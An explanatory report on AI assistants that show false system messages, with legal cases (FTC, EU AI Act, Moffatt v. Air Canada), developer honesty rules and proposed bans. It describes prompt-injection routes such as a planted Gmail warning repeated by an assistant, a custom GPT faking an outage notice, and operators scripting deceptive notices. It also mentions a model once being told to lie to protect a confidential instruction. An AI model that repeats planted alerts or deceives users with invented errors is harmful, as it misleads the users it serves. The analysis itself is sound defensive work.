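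This case is a closer parallel to a bank's chatbot than the fake scans are, because a familiar company ran a real program that presented the customer's own description of a problem as something it had detected.

Restoro and Reimage, two companies based in Cyprus, used pop-ups that looked like messages from Microsoft Windows and said the computer had a virus. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters quotes one that began "System warning!" People who ran the suggested scan were usually told of serious problems and urged to buy software for $27 to $58. Buyers had to phone a number to activate it, and the person who answered tried to sell them repairs for hundreds of dollars more, according to the FTC (2024). Callers were also told that routine error messages on their computers were signs of malware. Genuine system messages can therefore also be used for fraud if someone the user trusts misrepresents what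 they mean.

| Case | False statement | Legal theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative Marketing (2008) | A scan had found viruses, spyware or pornography | Deception under the FTC Act | A judgment of more than $163 million against one defendant, and $8.2 million from two others |
| Office Depot and Support.com (2019) | A scan had found symptoms of malware | Deception by Office Depot; supplying the means of deception by Support.com | $25 million and $10 million |
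| Restoro and Reimage (2024) | Windows had found a virus | Deception under the FTC Act and the Telemarketing Sales Rule | $26 million |

The $163 million judgment was against Kristy Ross, an officer of Innovative Marketing. The FTC reports that she appealed, partly on whether she had enough control over the company to be liable, and lost in February 2014. The companies in the other two cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's account of what they did.

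### When an assistant's message breaks US law

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A shop whose assistant wrongly tells customers that their payments have failed could therefore break the law by mistake. The FTC has no authority over banks, but other US regulators enforce similar prohibitions against them.

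In April 2024 the FTC gained a second tool, a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. A company or person breaks it by materially and falsely posing as a business, "directly or by implication", or by misrepresenting an affiliation with one. The FTC's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, lists examples including messages, advertisements and lookalike web addresses. It does not mention false system messages, but the FTC says the list is not exhaustive.

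The rule would cover the people behind "Plus 5.6", the custom GPT whose outage notice was made to look like OpenAI's. It would probably also cover someone who planted a false Gmail warning in an email for Gemini to repeat, because the warning would appear to come from Google. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant's own operator. If a shop's assistant writes "Your session has expired" when the session is still open, the shop is lying about its own system. That may be deception under the FTC Act, but it is not impersonation, because the shop isn't posing as anyone else.

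It is less clear whether a computer repair company impersonates Microsoft if its assistant writes "Windows has detected a virus on your computer". The company could argue that this was its own claim about Windows. If the sentence appears with a Windows logo and no sign of who wrote it, the FTC could argue that the company was posing as Microsoft by implication.

The distinction affects how the FTC can recover money. It brought the Innovative Marketing case under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not allow courts to order refunds for consumers. When a company has broken a specific rule, the FTC can still seek refunds by a faster route than it has for deception in general. It can also seek civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $53,088 per violation. To obtain penalties, it must show that the company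 knew, or that the circumstances implied it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and broke the rule. An operator that scripted a false notice in another company's name could therefore face penalties, while one whose model invented the notice would have a better defence, at least until customers complained.

The FTC brought five cases under the rule in its first year. The cases it named involved student loans, debt collection and a business opportunity, so they don't show how the rule applies to system messages.

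### The company that supplied the tool

Office Depot's employees showed customers the false results, but Support.com had supplied the program. The FTC charged Support.com with providing the "means and instrumentalities" for deception, and the company paid $10 million. A developer whose model writes false notices for a dishonest operator might seem to be in the same position.

A language model that writes false system messages is only weakly comparable to PC Health Check unless its developer built it for that purpose. The FTC alleged that Support.com had set up PC Health Check to report malware whenever a customer ticked a box, whereas a language model can write a false notice because it can write almost anything. The FTC considered making suppliers liable under the impersonation rule but dropped that provision from the final version after several commenters worried that it could cover suppliers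 who knew nothing of the fraud. It then asked for comments on a version covering suppliers, such as AI platforms, that knew or had reason to know that someone was using their product to harm consumers through impersonation.

Since then, the FTC has become more reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for what customers do with their products. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce false product reviews. *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*, an account by the law firm Hinch Newman, reports that the FTC found the original complaint legally inadequate and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. Two commissioners had objected in 2024 that Rytr itself had misrepresented nothing. The same argument would protect most model developers, but probably not one that sold an assistant with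 prewritten false virus alerts.

### California's spyware law

California's Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act, passed in 2004, deals more directly with false security messages. It prohibits inducing a computer's user to install software by intentionally misrepresenting that the installation is necessary for security or privacy, or to open, view or play particular content. The fake virus scans fit this description closely, and so would an assistant that a fraudster scripted to write "Your device is at risk. Install this update now" above a link to a program.

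The law concerns software, so it would not cover a false session notice that prompts only for a password, or a false "Payment sent" message. It also requires an intentional misrepresentation. If a model invents a missing security update while helping a customer, the customer may install something dangerous, but the operator has not intentionally misrepresented anything.

### Deception under the EU's AI Act

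Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

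An assistant built to collect bank passwords with false session notices could meet all three conditions. An operator that used the same notice to push visitors into creating accounts would also be deceiving them, but the lost minutes and unwanted emails would hardly amount to significant harm. The word "purposefully" makes the ban hard to apply to an error that the assistant invented on its own. Under the Act's introductory text, the harm need not be intended, but this does not mean a company can purposefully deceive people with a message it does not know is false.

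The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. It also added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect false system messages.

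### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires openness about AI rather than banning its use. Providers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say this is partly to keep people from relying on AI too much. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

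A bank can comply fully with the AI labelling duty in Article 50 even if its assistant gives false session notices, because the label does not show whether a notice is true. The European Commission points out that complying with Article 50 does not make such a notice lawful under other rules.

Two details in the guidelines could still help customers. The first is that agents must disclose that they are AI to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they ask for authorisation and when they report back. A false request for approval or a false "Payment sent" does the most damage at these steps, but this disclosure also only identifies the speaker as AI.

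The Commission's guidelines do not count simple rule-based replies as AI, so a session notice from a bank's ordinary software needs no AI label. When a service mixes AI-generated replies with material curated by people, the provider must disclose which outputs come from AI. If providers also distinguished AI replies from automatic notices, customers could learn that a message with an AI label is not the bank's own session notice. The guidelines do not explicitly extend the disclosure rule to automatic notices, so a provider might reasonably think that one announcement at the start of the chat is enough.

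Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Customers cannot see the mark, but if an operator denied that a model wrote a notice, it could help an investigator check. A separate duty to label AI-written text visibly applies only to text published to inform people about matters of public interest, so it does not cover session notices.

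### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Much of the law on deception requires someone who meant to deceive, and when a model invents an error, there may be no such person. A customer who loses money can still have a claim. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot.

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to a family funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its reply also linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

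Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

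Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone had lied, and the airline could not defend itself by pointing to the correct page, which was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Research on automation bias suggests that this is a realistic view of customers.

A small claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used. The case concerned a false notice of policy, like the login rule that Cursor's support bot gave customers, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a false status report. If a bank's assistant wrote "Payment sent" when it had not been, and the customer then paid a late fee, the customer would have a false statement, a reason to rely on it and a measurable loss. A customer who only had to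 sign in again after a false session notice would have no loss worth claiming.

This kind of liability gives companies a reason to make their assistants more accurate, but only for errors that customers discover, can prove and find worth pursuing. Moffatt, for example, had kept a screenshot of the conversation.

### Rules for apps and advertisements

App stores and advertising networks can act much faster than courts, and they do not have to prove that anyone lost money. Google's advertising policies treat ads that resemble system warnings, error messages, dialog boxes or notifications as misleading design. Google also forbids apps on its Google Play store from mimicking warnings from the operating system or other apps. These rules describe interface imitation more closely than any of the laws above, because they cover the form of a message as well as its truth. An ad drawn as a Windows error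 would break Google's rule even if the computer did have a fault.

Apple's App Review Guidelines prohibit apps with false information or features, including inaccurate device data, and apps that look confusingly similar to Apple's own products or interfaces. They also prohibit developers from advertising services that an iPhone app cannot provide, and give iPhone virus scanners as an example. None of these three rules mentions false system alerts, but a fake virus warning would probably break at least one of them.

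The platforms wrote these rules for content that a developer prepares in advance. A reviewer can reject an app that contains a drawing of a system dialog, but cannot read the replies a model will write after the review. It is also unclear whether an app "mimics" a warning when its assistant occasionally writes one by mistake. Browser-based chat services are outside both app stores. Rules for apps inside an assistant, such as the MCP Apps guideline against drawing system notifications, fill part of that gap, but they don't cover the assistant's own text.

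### Developers' rules for their models

Developers' rules apply to what an assistant writes wherever it displays the text, including in an imitation system message. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant not to mislead users by making deliberately false statements, or by withholding information or creating false impressions in ways that would harm their interests. It also asks the assistant to be open about its confidence, its capabilities and what it has done. The maker of a product can change the assistant's name and manner but cannot override the rule against lying to users.

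Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a similar standard. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including by creating false impressions with technically true statements. It should also be honest about what it did and did not do on a task. Operators may restrict what Claude talks about or give it a persona, but they may not turn it against the users it is serving. The constitution rules out manipulating users against their interests, such as through false urgency or threats. A scripted "Suspicious activity detected. Act now" would be both a lie and false urgency if no suspicious activity had been detected.

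Neither document has a rule about imitating system messages. Their general honesty rules cover false system messages, but leave open whether an assistant may word a true report as if it came from the bank's system. "Your session has expired" is true when the bank's server has just refused a request for that reason. But a customer who believes it may learn to trust the next such message, which the assistant could have invented.

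A rule against lying also depends on what information the model has. Suppose the bank's system prompt includes the instruction "The user's session has ended. Ask them to sign in again." The model can't check this without access to the server, and the instruction has an ordinary business purpose. Anthropic tells Claude to follow operators' instructions that plausibly have a legitimate reason, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful an instruction could be. Claude would therefore probably pass on the notice, whether or not it was true. It would have far better grounds to refuse if the prompt told it to display the notice every ten minutes, or to collect the password in the chat.

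Both developers say an assistant should treat instructions inside an email or a web page, including planted text, as information to consider rather than orders to follow. A model that did this reliably would not repeat a false alert as its own. But the experiments on role confusion showed that models can mistake who wrote a text even when it is correctly labeled.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always comply, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1. An operator can also choose an open model that another company trained under different rules, or retrain one to ignore its rules. The laws on deception would still apply to such an operator, but a regulator would have to find it to enforce them.

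## What an assistant should never say

Developers' general honesty rules forbid most false system messages but give an assistant little help with borderline cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It offers a useful test for more specific rules, which is whether one person can write a reply to a realistic prompt that another person recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule.

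Four kinds of statement may deserve an outright ban. The wordings below are proposals, not any developer's rules, and the first draft of each contains at least one mistake.

### Speaking as the system

An assistant that writes "Your session has expired" in the bare style of a notice hides the fact that a model wrote it. Even when the sentence is true, the customer gets used to seeing session notices in the chat, which is where a planted one would appear. A simple ban would be:

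> Never write text worded as if the device, application or service were speaking.

An assistant can report a true system event in its own voice, in about the same space as a standard notice: "The bank has ended your session. Please use the Sign in button at the top of the page." A designer could fairly object that the standard wording is short and familiar, and that a true notice harms nobody. No one knows how much the assistant's own wording protects users, because the experiments on trust in machines have not compared the two.

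### Reporting a state without evidence

A false "Payment sent" stops people from checking, and a false "Upload failed" makes them repair something that works. The draft ban is:

An assistant should never state as fact that an action has occurred, or that an error, threat or other system state exists, unless a tool result or a document in its input shows it.

The best argument against the ban is that much of technical support is guesswork. A customer whose form has stalled may be glad to hear that the session has probably timed out. The draft allows this because it covers only statements of fact. "Your session may have timed out. Does another page still show your balance?" is a guess, and it gives the customer a way to test it. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec takes a similar position on answers in general, ranking a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. It ranks giving no answer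 above both, so a guess still has to be reasonably good.

### Asking for a password or code

A password typed into a chat stays in the transcript, and a one-time code can let a thief into the account within a minute. The shortest possible ban is:

> Never ask for a password or a one-time code.

However, some legitimate tasks require a password or other secret. An agent that books train tickets may have to sign in to the customer's account, and a coding assistant may need an API key, a password-like string that lets one program use another.

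The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol prohibited servers from requesting sensitive information through its feature for asking users questions. The November 2025 version prohibited such requests only in forms, and moved them to a separate web page.

That history suggests that the assistant can do the work without receiving the password, as long as the host application offers an isolated way to sign in. If it doesn't, the assistant has to say that it can't do this step, and some customers will lose a service they wanted.

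### Inventing an error or a limit

A false reason for not helping sends people to the wrong remedy. A customer who reads "Service unavailable" will wait and try again, while one who reads "I can't discuss complaints here" can phone the bank. The draft is:

> Never mention an error or a limit that does not exist.

The difficulty is confidentiality. A bank may not want a suspected fraudster to learn why the assistant has stopped helping, and sometimes even a refusal reveals the reason.

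OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in October 2025. Its Model Spec preferred refusing to answer over lying, but lying over revealing confidential information. In one example, the model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the model should refuse to answer, because it would refuse whatever the instructions contained. The user then quotes the start of the instruction and asks whether the model has seen it recently, yes or no. Because a refusal would confirm the guess, the model should answer "NO", which OpenAI calls a lie of commission.

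Boaz Barak, who works on OpenAI's alignment team, writes in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) that OpenAI has since changed its Model Spec to tell the model not to lie even to protect a secret. In August 2026, OpenAI also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

An assistant can usually withhold a reason without inventing a false one. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says that Claude need not explain why it declines a task but should be open about declining, taking "the stance of a transparent conscientious objector". A patient questioner may still learn something from the pattern of its refusals, but the assistant can limit this by refusing every question of a certain kind, whatever the true answer is.

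### Six hard cases

An assistant should be able to write a login page with a sample session notice when a developer asks for one, because somebody has to write every login page. The draft rules on system notices and passwords both forbid this, since the page presents a message as coming from a service and has a password box. OpenAI lets its models invent government statistics for a satirical article on the grounds that the user can't reasonably expect them to be true. The developer doesn't expect the sample notice to be true either. The rules should therefore cover only what an assistant tells people about the system they are actually using.

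The exception for mock pages is risky because some chat applications display code as a finished page. Criminals used this feature to show a false outage notice on ChatGPT's own site. A working mock page could collect a real password, so the application should show it in a labelled preview that cannot send data.

In a game, a spaceship's computer announces, "Airlock sealed. Enter the captain's code." Three of the four drafts forbid this harmless line, one because it imitates a system notice, one because it requests a code, and one because it invents a limit. Stricter drafting would make matters worse. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written specifications, includes rules that apply even in fiction and even when the person affected consents.

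Applying most of these bans to fiction would be too strict, but an assistant should never ask for a real password, even in a story. If a player gives an email password to a fictional ship's computer, that password still opens a real account. The ban on requests should therefore cover any secret that opens a real account, but not a code for an imaginary airlock. The assistant should also step out of the story before reporting a real fault, since a player who reads "Your session has expired" in the middle of a game can't tell whether the message is part of the story.

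The bank's payment service returns a real error, "Error 4012: session expired", and the customer needs the exact code for the support desk. But the first draft of the rule forbids the assistant to repeat it. The obvious fix is to allow quotations that name their source, such as "The payment service returned 'Error 4012: session expired.'"

This reveals a worse mistake in the draft on evidence, which accepts any document in the assistant's input. That includes an email saying the customer's account is compromised, so the draft would have let Gemini repeat the warning hidden in one. Evidence has to come from a source in a position to know, such as a payment service replying about a payment. A stranger's email is not evidence about the state of a Gmail account.

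Suppose a trainer asks an assistant for a fake "Suspicious activity detected" message for a staff course on phishing. None of the bans applies, because the trainer knows the message is fake, but a criminal asking for the same text would know that too. No ban on imitation can be worded to distinguish the two requests, because the finished text may be identical. The assistant has to apply the rule against helping with fraud instead, which takes judgement.

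OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose and otherwise to assume good intentions. It considers scams hard to prevent through the model's behaviour alone, because the harm depends on how people use the text. When a user asks for a sample scam message, a sensible default would be to write an alert from an invented bank, with a dead link and notes on the warning signs. This would inconvenience a trainer who wants to test staff with a realistic email.

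An operator might instruct the assistant to say "Service unavailable" whenever it declines a request. The draft on invented errors correctly rules this out. It is less clear whether OpenAI's October 2025 rules do, because their rule against lying is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its bot, Fred, not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and Fred properly answers that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies.

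Deflecting a question about a supplier does the user little harm, but a false outage message can make someone waste an afternoon retrying or miss a deadline. This ban should therefore hold even if the operator explicitly instructs otherwise. The assistant can honestly cite the operator's restrictions instead, because they are real limits. "I can't help with tax questions here" is true if the operator has ruled tax questions out. When the law requires the model to omit information, OpenAI goes further and has it tell users what type of information it left out and why.

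The draft on evidence forbids the assistant to call something a scam unless a detector has fired or a document shows a threat. So if a customer mentions that a caller from "the bank's security team" wants them to move their savings to a safe account, the assistant can't say it's a scam. This is the most harmful mistake in any of the drafts, because a customer who isn't warned could lose all their savings.

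The assistant should be free to draw conclusions from what the customer has told it, as long as it says so: "What you describe is a common scam. I haven't checked your account. Don't move any money, and phone the number on your card." It should not write "Suspicious activity detected on your account", because nothing was detected.

OpenAI's guidance on physical danger applies fairly well to deciding how strong the signs should be before an assistant speaks up. Under that guidance, a model watching a video should say nothing when the user steps away from a lit stove, but should speak when black smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI also marks "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping, and the sentence would be a false status report too if the assistant cannot contact the police. A warning in the assistant's own voice would probably do less damage to the bank's fraud alerts,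 since false alarms weaken true ones mainly when customers cannot tell them apart.

The repaired wordings are as follows.

| Ban | Wording after repair |
|---|---|
| Speaking as the system | Never present your own words as a notice from the system the user is using. Report its state in your own voice. You may quote a real message if you name the program that sent it. |
| Reporting without evidence | Never state as fact that a system is in some state, or that an action took place, without evidence from a source in a position to know. Mark guesses as guesses. You may warn of a danger you infer from what the user has told you, if you say so. |
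| Asking for secrets | Never ask the user to enter in the conversation a secret that opens a real account or authorises a real payment. No story, test or instruction changes this. Point to the application's own sign-in, or say that you cannot do this step. |
| Inventing errors or limits | Never claim a false error, limit or rule in order to avoid a task or influence the user, even if the operator tells you to. You may decline without giving a reason, but make clear that you are declining. |

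Every rule except the ban on asking for secrets also needs an exemption for samples and fiction that the user asked for and would not take as true.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules. Its constitution grants that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that people who write rules cannot foresee every situation. Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule can affect a model's behaviour more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself above helping. By the same reasoning, a model penalised in training for saying "session expired" might become evasive about real errors, though nobody seems to have tested this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees that relying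 on judgement is, in principle, more robust when circumstances change.

Barak prefers rules because people can debate a rule, decide on it and then rely on it, even if they lost the debate. He thinks Anthropic overlooks this. He still wants models to use judgement, but as judges do, to interpret the rules in unforeseen cases and not to make up their own. OpenAI adds the practical argument that a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. A bank's assistant, for example, may have no way to tell whether its text will appear in a chat bubble or a dialog box.

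Research raises concerns about relying on either a model's judgement or fixed rules. Developers often train models on the choices of annotators, the people or programs that decide which of two replies better fits a set of principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that annotators frequently make these choices arbitrarily, so a model trained to show good judgement may partly be learning their whims. But fixed rules also need interpretation, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles cannot determine their own application. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the method of interpretation can substantially change what a model does with the same rule in the same situation. It also reworded rules to make models' interpretations more consistent without much change in meaning, which is a good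 reason to word rules carefully. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on legal theory, where precedents guide conduct alongside rules. The hard cases above could serve as precedents if developers trained and tested models on them.

Anthropic names three conditions that favour a fixed rule: errors are severe, individual judgement may not be robust enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Asking users for real passwords meets all three, because the loss can be large, models misjudge who wrote a text, and attackers could use any exception as their excuse.

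There is a further argument for this ban, which follows from Barak's point about reliance although he doesn't apply it to passwords. If genuine assistants never ask for passwords in the conversation, customers can learn that every such request is false. Suppose that out of 100,000 chats, 100 contain an honest request for a password and one contains a fraudulent request. The share of requests that are fraudulent is

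fraudulent / (honest + fraudulent) = 1 / 101, or about 1 percent

Suppose customers receive 100 honest requests for every fraudulent one. A customer who complies will be right about 99% of the time, and will reasonably keep complying. If developers eliminate 99 of the honest requests, half of those that remain are fraudulent, and if they eliminate the last one too, all are. Even a rare exception therefore makes fraud harder to recognize. With no exceptions, customers only have to notice the request on the screen, which should be easier than noticing that a padlock or picture is missing. But they still have to know the rule and remember it when they badly want to finish a loan form.

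This benefit doesn't extend to false reports and invented errors, because a customer can't tell from "Payment sent" whether the assistant had evidence. For those, a fixed rule mainly helps testers, who can compare a reply with the record of what happened. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and testers could write similar ones for these bans. They would need judgement to decide whether a source was in a position to know, but a claim with no source at all plainly breaks the rule.

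The ban on speaking as the system is the hardest to justify as a rigid rule. Reasonable readers will disagree about when a short sentence passes for a system message, so this ban fails OpenAI's test more often than the others do. It would work better as a strong default with examples than as a prohibition that penalizes every short sentence.

### When an attacker controls the words

A rule trained into a model affects only the text that model writes, so how much it helps against an attacker depends on whether the attack uses that text.

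| Route | What the model's rules can do | What the host application can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Stop the model repeating the alert, if it recognises the text as planted | Remove hidden text and restrict links |
| Third-party app | Stop the model repeating false text from the app, but not what the app draws itself | Show which app is speaking and keep it inside its frame |
| Deceptive operator | Make the model refuse a scripted lie, until the operator changes models | Little, if the operator also runs the host application |
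| Counterfeit assistant | Nothing | Nothing, since the real application is not involved |

A model's rules could have mattered in the case of "Plus 5.6", the custom GPT with the false outage notice. The creator of a custom GPT is in no position to know whether ChatGPT has an outage, so a model that followed the repaired rule on evidence would have had grounds to refuse. But a bank can know about its own sessions, so its assistant would have to trust what the bank tells it about them.

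Banning assistants from asking for secrets may also give customers some protection against a counterfeit assistant. The attacker's software won't obey the ban, but a customer who has never seen a genuine assistant ask for a password has a reason to stop when the counterfeit does. This is another inference, which an experiment could test by teaching only some customers the rule and then showing all of them the same request.

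Other protections are outside the model's control. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product. The application sets each message's role and the label the user sees, and the model can't set either. Only the application can provide a sign-in page the model can't read or hold a payment until the customer approves it.

The protocols already make the host application responsible for some of this, such as showing who is asking and where a sign-in page leads. Agent Client Protocol also requires the application to let users review and change their answers before it sends a form.

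The host application can also display a false system message that the model refused to write. If an assistant refuses to write "Service unavailable", the operator can program the application to detect the refusal and display those words in its place. The customer then reads a false error even though the model followed every rule. To catch this, a tester would have to compare the model's output with what the customer saw, and the operator controls access to the output.
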